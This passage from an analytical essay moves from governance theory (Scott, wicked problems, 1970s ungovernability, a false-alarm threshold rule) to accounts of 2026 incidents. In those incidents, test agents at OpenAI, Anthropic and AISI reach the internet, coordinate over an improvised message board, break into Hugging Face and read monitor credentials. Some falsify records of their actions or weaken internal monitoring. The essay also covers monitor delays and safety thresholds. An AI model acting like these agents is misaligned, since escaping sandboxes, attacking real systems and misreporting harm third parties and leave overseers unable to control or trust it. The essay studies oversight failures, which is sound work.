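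Scott's first example is German forestry. In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony began to measure forests by the timber they would yield, then planted forests that were easy to measure, with rows of same-age Norway spruce. The first generation of trees grew very well on soil that the old mixed forest had built up. The second often grew much worse. A forester who checked only the timber would have found nothing wrong for most of a century.

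Scott argues that simplification leads to disaster when combined with excessive faith in scientific planning, a state willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist. Tanzania's government, for instance, moved at least five million people into planned villages in the 1970s, often onto land that fit the planners' maps better than it suited the crops. Scott thinks such planners ignored *metis*, the practical knowledge people gain from long experience in one place.

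The cod fishery fits only half of this account. The ministry reduced a living stock to a number of tonnes and discounted the fishermen's practical knowledge. But Canada was a democracy in which fishermen could complain loudly, and the pressure to keep fishing came largely from people whose jobs depended on it. A government can evidently make this kind of mistake without coercing anyone.

The economist Brad DeLong objected that Scott had largely repeated Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning without admitting it. The anthropologist Fernando Coronil made nearly the opposite complaint, that Scott concentrates on states and neglects the damage markets do by simplifying. Another anthropologist, Tania Murray Li, questioned the sharp distinction between official plans and local knowledge, since local practices often develop in response to earlier government schemes. Many inshore fishermen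 in Newfoundland used diesel boats and electronic fish-finders, which supports her point.

Scott mostly studies failures, but the campaign that eradicated smallpox also depended on standard records and central planning. Scott accepts that legibility makes many public services possible, so an official cannot tell from simplification alone that a plan will fail.

### Wicked problems

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught planning and design at Berkeley, argued in 1973 that officials misjudge problems by treating them like problems in engineering or chess. A chess problem is "tame" because everyone agrees what counts as a solution and can check whether a move achieves it. They called most public policy problems "wicked" and listed ten properties that distinguish them from tame ones.

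Several of these properties make it hard to detect that a policy has failed. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, so street crime may be a problem of policing, poverty or street lighting, depending on whom one asks. It has no stopping rule, so officials stop when they run out of money or patience. There is no final test of a solution, because its effects keep spreading for years. Each attempt also changes the situation, so nobody can repeat it under the same conditions. Rittel and Webber conclude that "one cannot first understand, then solve", a line that Song and colleagues quote.

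Later scholars have found the category of wicked problems too blunt. B. Guy Peters argued in 2017 that few problems have all ten properties, and that many problems called wicked are merely difficult. John Alford and Brian Head proposed instead that problems are wicked to different degrees, depending on how well people understand them and how far those involved agree. Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe went further in 2019, arguing that the contrast between wicked and tame problems rests on an idealised picture of science, and that calling a problem wicked encourages people either to despair or to look for a special method to solve it.

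Alford and Head's approach fits the cod case better than a single label does. The number of cod in the sea was uncertain but had a right answer, while there was no right answer to how many jobs the government should sacrifice to protect them. The Harris panel warned that Ottawa might want fewer fishermen while the province wanted as many jobs as possible. The minister's choice of 235,000 tonnes settled the argument about jobs as if the number of fish were no longer in doubt.

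### The ungovernability scare of the 1970s

While Canada was preparing to take over the cod fishery, others were losing confidence in government altogether. Oil prices had quadrupled, inflation and unemployment were rising together, and strikes were frequent. In 1975 Michel Crozier, Samuel Huntington and Joji Watanuki published *The Crisis of Democracy*, a report for the Trilateral Commission, a private group of prominent people from North America, Western Europe and Japan.

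Huntington's chapter on the United States had the most influence. He argued that the political movements of the 1960s had brought in new groups who demanded more spending on education and welfare. He thought the movements had also weakened respect for authority, which left the government less able to meet these demands. Polls seemed to support him. In 1964, about three quarters of Americans said they trusted the federal government to do what was right most of the time, but little more than a third said so ten years later. Huntington concluded that there were "potentially desirable limits to the indefinite extension of political democracy".

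Anthony King, a political scientist at the University of Essex, reached a similar diagnosis of Britain in his article "Overload", published the same year. He argued that voters held the government responsible for more and more, including prices and jobs, while its success depended on a growing number of people who might not cooperate. Coal miners, for instance, went on strike in early 1974, and the prime minister called an election over the dispute and lost. King suggested that political scientists should spend less time on making government work better and more on reducing the number of its tasks.

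In *Ungovernability*, Offe separates the structure of this argument from its politics. In the pure case, a set of institutions produces demands that the same institutions cannot handle. Elections, for example, reward parties for making promises, which then exceed what any elected government can deliver. An earthquake that overwhelms a government falls outside the pure case because its institutions did not cause the earthquake. Most real crises fall in between. Hurricane Katrina in 2005, for example, combined a storm with badly maintained levees and chaotic emergency management.

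Offe's main point is that the diagnosis does not determine the remedy. If demands exceed capacity, a conservative can conclude that government should promise less, and a social democrat that it needs more resources and stronger institutions. Either remedy would close the gap, and an observer's choice between them depends at least partly on his politics.

In a 1979 article, Richard Rose argued that writers used "ungovernability" too loosely and confused whether a government is effective with whether its citizens consent to it. A government that loses some effectiveness and some consent may face public indifference well before it faces revolt. Rose regarded ungovernability as a "temporary phase" that a political system can pass through by changing its institutions.

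Rose's forecast has proved more accurate than the alarmed ones. No democracy in the Trilateral Commission's three regions collapsed under the demands placed on it. British inflation fell from about 24 per cent in 1975 to about 5 per cent in 1983, and the government defeated another long miners' strike, which began in 1984. Governments also survived without giving up most of their tasks, since the large welfare states of the 1970s mostly still exist.

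*The Crisis of Democracy* (1975) was right about some of the symptoms. Americans' trust in the federal government has never returned to its 1964 level, and in recent polls only about a fifth of Americans say they trust it. But the report wrongly inferred that a distrusted government would soon be unable to govern.

Supporters of the warnings can reply that governments escaped because they heeded them, by fighting the unions and giving central banks more independence. This is possible, but it is as hard to check as whether a fire crew was right to withdraw early. The warnings also gave no date or measurable criterion for ungovernability, so nobody could have shown at the time that they were wrong.

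### Who gains from calling a problem ungovernable?

The claim that government cannot solve a problem is useful to anyone who would prefer it not to try. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman described the "futility" argument, that attempts at reform will fail, as one of three standard objections to reform. The argument appeals to speakers because they can oppose a reform without opposing its aim. For example, a landlord can say that rent control never works without saying that he likes high rents.

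Hayek argued that society is too complex for any planner to understand, and that economic decisions should therefore be left to the market. Jessop (1999), in *The Governance of Complexity and the Complexity of Governance*, agrees that society is complex but rejects Hayek's conclusion, because plans and markets are not the only choices. Companies, unions and public bodies can also negotiate, and they have had at least some success in many fields.

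The left has used the claim too. Offe recalls that in 1975 Heinz Kühn, the Social Democratic premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, warned that West Germany would become ungovernable if the Christian Democrats won the next federal election. He implied that only a Social Democratic government could keep the trade unions from militant action.

A claim that government is overloaded can also become true because governments act on it. Offe argues that from the 1980s many governments responded to the supposed overload by privatising water, energy, transport and other services, and so gave up some of their power to decide how those services work. If a minister is told today that the government cannot control water bills, that may be true because an earlier minister privatised the water supply.

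A landlord may be right about rent control even if he has a motive for his view. We can check claims like his against Mayntz's definition from the first section. Someone who claims that a problem is ungovernable should be able to name the goal, list the instruments governments have tried, and say what result would change his mind.

### Can politics steer society at all?

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought the problem was more fundamental than overload. In his theory, modern society consists of separate systems, each of which processes everything in its own terms. The economy deals in payments, the law in what is legal or illegal, and science in what is true or false. Politics is just another of these systems and has no position above the rest.

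If a government taxes coal to protect the climate, businesses respond to the change in their costs rather than to the purpose of the tax. They may burn less coal, move abroad or raise prices. Luhmann concluded that a system can steer only itself, so politics can disturb the economy but cannot determine how it responds.

Fritz Scharpf debated this with Luhmann at a congress of German political scientists in 1988. He replied that people and organisations act, rather than systems, and that they can understand more than one kind of reason. A company's directors know what a law is for, and they may negotiate with ministers about it. Scharpf also had evidence that policy mattered. He had compared how Austria, Britain, Sweden and West Germany coped with the economic crisis of the 1970s, and found that Austria and Sweden kept unemployment much lower for years. He attributed this largely to how their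 governments, central banks and unions worked together.

Renate Mayntz, who directed the Max Planck institute in Cologne with Scharpf, also looked for the obstacles in organisations. When governments try to reform health care, for example, they meet resistance from doctors' associations and insurers that can block the reforms. She distinguished the state's ability to steer from how easily a particular field can be steered. Both vary, so researchers have to investigate them case by case.

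The dispute is partly over the word "steer". Luhmann could accept that a coal tax reduces coal burning, and Scharpf could accept that the government did not control exactly how. But the dispute still matters for detection, because if Luhmann is right that politics can never steer anything outside itself, every policy is beyond control from the start and there is nothing to detect. If Mayntz and Scharpf are right, a government can hope to tell which policies work and which do not.

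Scharpf and Mayntz did not think governments could simply give orders. Scharpf argued that hierarchy loses its advantages when the parties depend on one another across many boundaries and their relations keep changing. Mayntz pointed to networks in which organisations negotiate towards a joint result, such as a city plan. Scharpf added that negotiation often takes place "in the shadow of hierarchy". For example, a packaging industry may agree to a recycling scheme much sooner if it expects the government to pass a law should it refuse.

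### Planning for failure

In *Governance and Metagovernance*, Jessop (2002) doubts that governing through negotiation avoids failure. Markets, states and networks all fail, and he considers failure the most likely outcome when a governing system pursues several goals over a wide area and a long time. He also calls governance failure "routine", which is a reason to plan for it.

Jessop recommends three habits to those who govern. They should decide what outcome would be acceptable if a policy only partly succeeds, and keep checking results against it. They should also maintain several ways of governing, even if this looks wasteful, so that they can switch when one stops working. Jessop bases this second habit on Ashby's law of requisite variety. Finally, they should practise what he calls irony: they should "recognize the likelihood of failure but proceed as if success were possible". He contrasts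 this with the attitude of cynics, who also expect policies to fail but deny the failures or present them as successes.

The first two habits would have helped with the cod. The ministry relied on one strategy, and when that strategy failed, the ministry applied it less strictly. It had no backup method that did not depend on counting the fish.

Jessop's claim that most policies fail is harder to assess because it depends on how much success is enough, and he attributes many apparent successes to the variety of standards people apply. If anything short of complete success counts as failure, then failure is routine, but a governor can learn little from it about when to give up. Jessop also admits that the choice between ways of governing can go wrong like any other choice.

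### Governability as something made

Song and colleagues question an assumption behind the idea of misjudgement, that a situation is either governable or not before anyone tries to govern it. They argue that governing produces governability in two ways.

First, a governor's capacity depends on how others respond. A ministry may have money, staff and legal powers, but it controls a fishery only if the fishers comply, resist less than they could, or adapt the rules to their own purposes. Song and colleagues take this idea from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who treated power as a result of people's obedience, not its cause. On this view, a ministry can learn its real capacity only after it acts.

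Second, governing changes what is governed. Governments that introduce tradable fishing quotas tend to treat fishers as full-time entrepreneurs, and the fishers who stay in the industry may come to see themselves that way. Quotas may then work well, even if they would have been unworkable among the fishers who were there before.

One example is the kelp harvest in the Iroise Sea, off Brittany. In 2007 the French government created a marine park there, whose managers had no regulatory power. The managers ran a forum for everyone who used the area and took the harvesters' incomes into account, and many harvesters came to accept them. With that support, the park could research kelp stocks, help write harvesting rules and track boats to allocate zones. Before 2007, an assessor who listed the park's legal powers would have predicted that it could govern very little.

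If this is right, no assessment can fully determine beforehand whether a situation is governable. A governor can still learn something in advance by trying a measure in one bay before applying it to the whole coast, and by asking the people concerned whether they would accept it. But acceptance does not change some limits. Even if every fisherman in Newfoundland had agreed with the quota of 266,000 tonnes, the cod would still have declined. Song and colleagues include nature in their account of how a system responds to governing, but their examples work best where the response depends on people.

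They acknowledge that their approach is weak at producing policy recommendations. For example, a minister who has to set a quota by February must decide before she can learn from the results how much capacity she has to govern.

### When should a governor act as if control is lost?

A governor who cannot be sure can still compare the two errors. Let p be the probability that control is lost, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Each cost is how much worse the error is than the right decision would have been. If the governor acts as if control is lost, she expects to lose (1 − p) × F, because she is wrong only when control is intact. If she carries on, she expects to lose p × M. Acting is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which means when

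p > F ÷ (F + M).

If missing a loss of control and acting on a false alarm are equally harmful, a decision-maker should act once a loss of control is more likely than not. If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, she should act once the probability of a loss of control exceeds 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 per cent.

The rule might apply to the cod fishery as follows. Suppose that closing the fishery for one year would have prevented a collapse that would otherwise close it for 20. A false alarm would lose one year of fishing, and a miss would lose 19 more years than a timely closure, so the ministry should close the fishery once the probability of collapse passes 1 ÷ 20, or 5 per cent. The fishery's value, which Emery puts at more than $700 million in 1991, doesn't affect this threshold because only the ratio of the two losses matters. A minister who looks no further than an election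 in three years would count only two extra years of closure for a miss, so he would wait until the probability passed 1 ÷ 3, or about 33 per cent. Offe describes this short-sightedness as a typical failing of rich democracies.

The rule does not work if nobody can estimate the probability. In 1987 an honest estimate from the ministry's scientists would have been far below 5 per cent, because it would have come from the same data that misled them into believing the stock was large. And if reasonable experts put the probability anywhere between 0.5 and 10 per cent, a governor cannot use a threshold of 2 per cent to decide what to do.

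The rule also works badly when the possible harm is extreme. If a miss counts as infinitely bad, the threshold falls to zero, and the governor must act on any suspicion. If she also suspects that acting could cause a disaster, the rule requires her both to act and not to act.

There is usually an option between the two choices that the simple version assumes. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 50. A partial measure that does 0.1 units of harm and would avert half the damage from a miss is then worth taking once the probability of danger passes 0.4 per cent. Waiting can be better still if a new survey is due next month and the danger grows slowly. The minister's quota of 235,000 tonnes was a partial measure too, but by his own account it would at best keep the stock at its existing size.

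A governor who acts whenever the probability is exactly 2 per cent will be wrong 49 times out of 50. After a few unnecessary closures, fishermen may stop complying, which would make the next closure take more effort and achieve less.

Finally, the losses usually fall on different people, who will disagree about how to weigh them. A closure in 1989 would have put plant workers out of a job at once, while much of the benefit would have gone to people who were still at school. The same disagreement affects claims that a problem is ungovernable. To someone who wants less government, withdrawing from a task that the state could have managed is a gain. F is then negative, so under the rule he should declare the problem ungovernable, however unlikely it is to be so.

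## How quickly have AI developers noticed that their agents were out of control?

On 27 June 2026, a security alert led OpenAI staff to a group of AI agents that were misusing an internal service. The staff could have stopped the agents, at the risk of a false alarm, but let them continue. Two weeks later, agents in the same kind of test broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August, with a timeline that is often precise to the minute. According to the report, people at the company saw signs of trouble about eight weeks before anyone there understood how serious it was.

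### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI trains and tests many of its agents in environments meant to be cut off from the internet. In the spring of 2026 these agents could download software from a shared internal service, and in April they began leaving files on it, which OpenAI had not intended. On 12 May an agent left a note asking for a file it needed for its task. Other agents found such notes the next day and started leaving their own, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through the service.

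Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access, so detection was quick. Recognition failed because the information did not reach the people who could act on it. OpenAI does not say what the team did next, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the message board existed.

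Meanwhile, OpenAI kept training the model that would later lead the attack. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs and found that agents had probed off-limits infrastructure more and more often, and that the training had sometimes rewarded them for it. So the delay gave the agents more time to learn the behaviour that OpenAI had failed to notice.

The alert of 27 June came the day after agents gained administrator rights over the shared service. Responders traced the activity to agents working on ExploitGym, the break-in benchmark, and found that these agents were using the service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run. They had diagnosed much of the problem but did not recognise that the agents were out of control.

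OpenAI does not explain this advice. One possible reason is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so an alert about hacking can look like a sign that the test is working. The staff may also have grown used to such behaviour, as NASA's engineers did with damaged O-rings, but a single decision is weak evidence of that.

The agents continued for another week, until the service broke down under the load late on 4 July. After an alert the next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

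OpenAI's staff responded quickly, but they repaired only a software flaw. The agents still had tasks they could not solve and still tended to look for ways around them. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again.

### The attack and its discovery

The agents set up a new message board on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. By 13 July they had run their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it had used them mainly on agents that wrote code for the company, not on those in training or testing. None of the agents told a person what was happening, and OpenAI reports no alert until 19 July, 11 days after the agents set up the message board.

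The attack faded before OpenAI knew about it. METR found that activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but could not establish why they ended.

Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. By then OpenAI knew that agents in a hacking test had recently taken over one of its own services, but nobody had yet connected that takeover to the break-in at Hugging Face.

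At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity. The cause was a separate attack in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

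On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the network address of OpenAI's internal service. OpenAI then recognised that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July. OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out if the agents had left its infrastructure alone, although Hugging Face's investigators might have traced the address to OpenAI.

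Shutting everything down took even longer. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had stopped all work with the family of models that led the attack. On 29 July they found and shut down one more version.

OpenAI recognised the attack on Hugging Face nine days after the first break-in, but about 55 days after its own team had seen agents on the internet without permission. The longer delay is a better measure of the company's control over its agents, because staff investigated two alerts during it and resumed testing after the second. More sensors alone would not have fixed this, since somebody at OpenAI had evidence of the problem for much of that time.

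### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the tests, because it wanted to measure the full extent of what its models could do. It argues that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour, and supports this with experiments it ran after the incident:

- Filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe.
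- A second model that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.
- When the models ran with the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's public coding agent, their tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure could fall to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level.

The result for the filters shows little about detecting a loss of control. ExploitGym tasks require agents to break into software, so a filter that flags such work would also flag an honest attempt, and would have prevented the attack by blocking the whole test. The reviewing model is more relevant because it assesses individual actions, but OpenAI does not say how often the model flags harmless ones.

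A hundredfold reduction in bad behaviour would be a large improvement, but it may not be enough for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once. If the reduction had applied evenly to the 700 or so agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have joined. Seven agents might have achieved far less, but a single agent started the message board.

OpenAI also says that it has since begun monitoring agents' reasoning, and that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, but an incident is easier to catch when its details are already known. An alert would also have helped only if the response had been better than the one on 27 June.

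OpenAI has changed its procedure to address that second problem. It now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false. In June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, but the new rule makes any remaining doubt a reason to stop. The rule may be hard to follow consistently if false alarms are common, and OpenAI has not given a false-alarm rate for the new monitor.

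### What the outside investigators could check

The investigators from METR and Redwood Research confirmed much of what the agents had done, but they could not confirm what OpenAI's staff had known. OpenAI limited their investigation to 26 June to 13 July, which left out the sightings in May and the alert of 19 July. OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for improvement were also outside their scope. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it was published. They also did not assess whether OpenAI's filters would have prevented the attack, though they thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

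OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. It took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that, while drafting the report, it considered how its choices might affect other companies' willingness to invite investigators.

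The amount of material also limited the investigation. Many transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR cannot rule out that these agents misled the investigators. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had falsified the record of some of their own actions, in what seem to have been small trials.

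The account of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, comes from OpenAI alone. Its embarrassing details, such as the decision of 27 June, make it more credible, but nobody outside the company has verified it.

### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which develops Claude, to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 23 July the company began to review 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. Claude was told in these tests that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests.

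The evidence had been in the transcripts all along. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the company it was attacking was real, but continued the attack. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The public registry's automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic found out only from its review in July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

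Anthropic missed a fourth incident, from January, in its first search. It discovered the incident in August while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs in total, so unless each run produced several transcripts, fewer than one in a million of the transcripts Claude reviewed came from these incidents. A search for something so rare depends heavily on the reviewer, and Claude is from the same family as the models under investigation.

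The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had its own incident days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its tests deliberately give agents open internet access and disable some of their safety filters. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI detected unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July. Cyber Daily reports that AISI began investigating within an hour, and that it found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), dates the activity to 25–28 July and describes the attempts as unsuccessful, with no known harm.

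| Incident | Start | First signal | Recognition | Who noticed | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | Internet access on 8 July, break-in on 11 July | 19 July at OpenAI; unknown at Hugging Face | 20 July | Hugging Face found the break-in; OpenAI's staff linked it to their agents | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic: first three incidents | April for the earliest | 23 July | 24 July | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July |
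| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | August | August | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for METR | September |
| AISI: cybersecurity test | 25 July | 28 July | Unknown; investigation began within an hour of the signal | AISI | 4 August |

Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, which gives no dates.

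AISI noticed its incident in about three days, much sooner than the two companies noticed theirs. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agents' behaviour was more severe than AISI had anticipated. An alarm for unusual outgoing data can still work in that situation, because nobody has to predict what the agents will do. But AISI ran only 122 attempts, and its staff may have been unusually watchful because OpenAI's attack had been in the news for a week.

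The table can include only incidents that someone has noticed. A table of publicly known cases compiled at the end of June 2026 would have included none of these incidents, although two of Anthropic's had already happened. The longest delays are likely to be missing, because the delay for an undiscovered incident is still growing. The table also makes companies that search their records look worse than companies that do not, since Anthropic would have had no entries if it had not searched.

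### Late monitoring and duties without owners

A month before the attack on Hugging Face, researchers from the University of Oxford, the research organisation SaferAI and elsewhere examined how AI companies supervise the agents that write their code. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied three hazard analysis methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to an imaginary AI company built from the published policies of real ones.

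One definition of loss of control depends partly on time. A company has lost control if it can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the changes its agents make before serious harm follows.

Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports, from the analysis, that OpenAI monitors about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of around 30 minutes, and that people at Anthropic read roughly 30 summaries of agents' work a week. At either company, a warning may arrive after an employee has approved the agent's code and added it to the company's software.

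A monitor that reports misbehaviour after 30 minutes can be too slow. On 11 July, agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38, and by 05:04 they had posted working credentials for Hugging Face's systems on their message board. A monitor with a 30-minute delay would have reported the theft after hundreds of other agents could already use the credentials. It could still have helped by catching earlier misbehaviour, since the agents had been on the internet for three days. Each step they took had narrowed the range of situations from which control could be recovered, so a delay that was tolerable on 8 July was too long by 11 July.

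Carlucci and colleagues also looked for the people responsible for each safety measure. Published policies describe access controls and monitoring in some detail, but they name nobody in charge of several important duties, including reporting incidents, assessing catastrophic risks, and pausing or restricting a model. California law requires the risk assessments, so outsiders should be able to find out who makes them. The policies name someone who can approve a model for temporary use before an audit is complete, but nobody who can withdraw it.

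These are gaps in public documents, and a company may have assigned the duties privately. Carlucci and colleagues do not claim that any particular company has failed to assign them. But OpenAI's plans after the attack suggest that some of the gaps also existed in practice. The company intends to specify which teams must take part when agents misbehave, and to clarify who may pause or stop the agents' work. If that authority had been clear on 27 June, someone other than the on-call staff might have made the decision, although that person could still have decided wrongly.

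Other weaknesses develop gradually. Companies add exceptions to the rules on what agents may do and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Agents also explain their own code to reviewers, who may then judge the code by that explanation. One of the methods Carlucci and colleagues used assumes that everyone in the system is trying to do the job well, so it would miss an agent that was working against its controls. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*).

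### Configuration errors or failing control?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. The company and its partner had left an internet connection open, and Claude had attacked real systems, mistaking them for part of an exercise. On this view, the remedy is to close the connection and check the next test more carefully. OpenAI similarly called its incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. It says the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data.

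The opposing view is that these companies no longer know what their agents are doing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes from OpenAI's report that the company's monitoring was inadequate, and warns that a similar failure could lead to an attack on a bank or a hospital. Claude reached real systems through an open connection, but that does not explain why Anthropic took months to notice.

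Anthropic has since moved some way towards this second view. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It had rerun parts of the incident with Mythos 5, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but it behaved much as before until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to reckless behaviour and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It still maintains that isolating the tests from the internet, as planned, would have prevented the incidents.

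Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads agents' written reasoning after they have finished, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did better, and Anthropic reports that the newest of these catch this behaviour reliably. OpenAI's plan relies heavily on reading agents' reasoning, though its monitors also examine agents' actions.

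AISI's incident is hard to explain as a configuration error, because AISI had connected the agents to the internet on purpose. A company can close a connection it opened by accident, but many useful agents need internet access, so their developers have to be able to tell when the agents misuse it.

The limited harm is also weaker evidence of control than it seems. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an experimental model stopped on its own after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic reran the incident from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack.

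## Do AI safety thresholds show when a limit has been passed?

The alarms in the previous section went off only after agents had misbehaved, if they went off at all. Before releasing a model, AI companies also test what it could do, and they decide in advance which results would require them to add safeguards or stop.

### How a threshold works

To set a safety threshold, a developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and describes the level at which existing safeguards would no longer be enough. Staff then test new models for that ability. If a model reaches the level, the developer must provide stronger safeguards or halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that companies usually test before release, during training and after release, and that testers try to draw out everything a model can do. A model that fails a test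 only because it lacked the right tools would look safer than it is.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, the company must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it plans no release. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), when a Google DeepMind model reaches an "alert threshold", the company's safety councils review the response plan.

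OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. Neither condition includes a number, so OpenAI has to judge how many systems count as "many".

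### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent.

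For two weeks, OpenAI had also paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold longer. Astra and the attack on Hugging Face were both reasons for these pauses, so the pauses do not show what the threshold alone would have achieved.

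On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws in the process. Experts then tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra broke out of the browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account.

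This is strong evidence that Astra can attack some well-protected systems. OpenAI's conclusion that it can attack "many" is a judgement, but a cautious one, since the company had a commercial reason to conclude otherwise.

OpenAI acted on its doubts, so the stricter controls began 25 days before it resolved them. The declaration did not stop the release. In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were good enough to release Astra soon, with the most advanced hacking abilities limited at first to a small group of testers.

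### The burden of proof

A test can show that a model is below a threshold, show that it is above, or be inconclusive. Suppose a developer's tests are inconclusive for 40 models, 5 of which are dangerous. A policy that requires safeguards only after proof of danger leaves those 5 without any. A policy that requires safeguards unless the developer can prove safety covers all 5, but also 35 harmless models. By the rule for weighing misjudgements in an earlier section, the second policy is better if a miss does more than seven times as much harm as a false alarm.

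Anthropic (2026) reports that it has followed the second policy when models came close to a threshold and its tests could not show whether they had crossed it. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

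Anthropic had similar trouble with a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that less would depend on judging whether a model had reached the threshold.

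Precaution costs money and interrupts useful work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as running the models it watches. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. When that happens, a person using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that another company's software sends to Astra stops.

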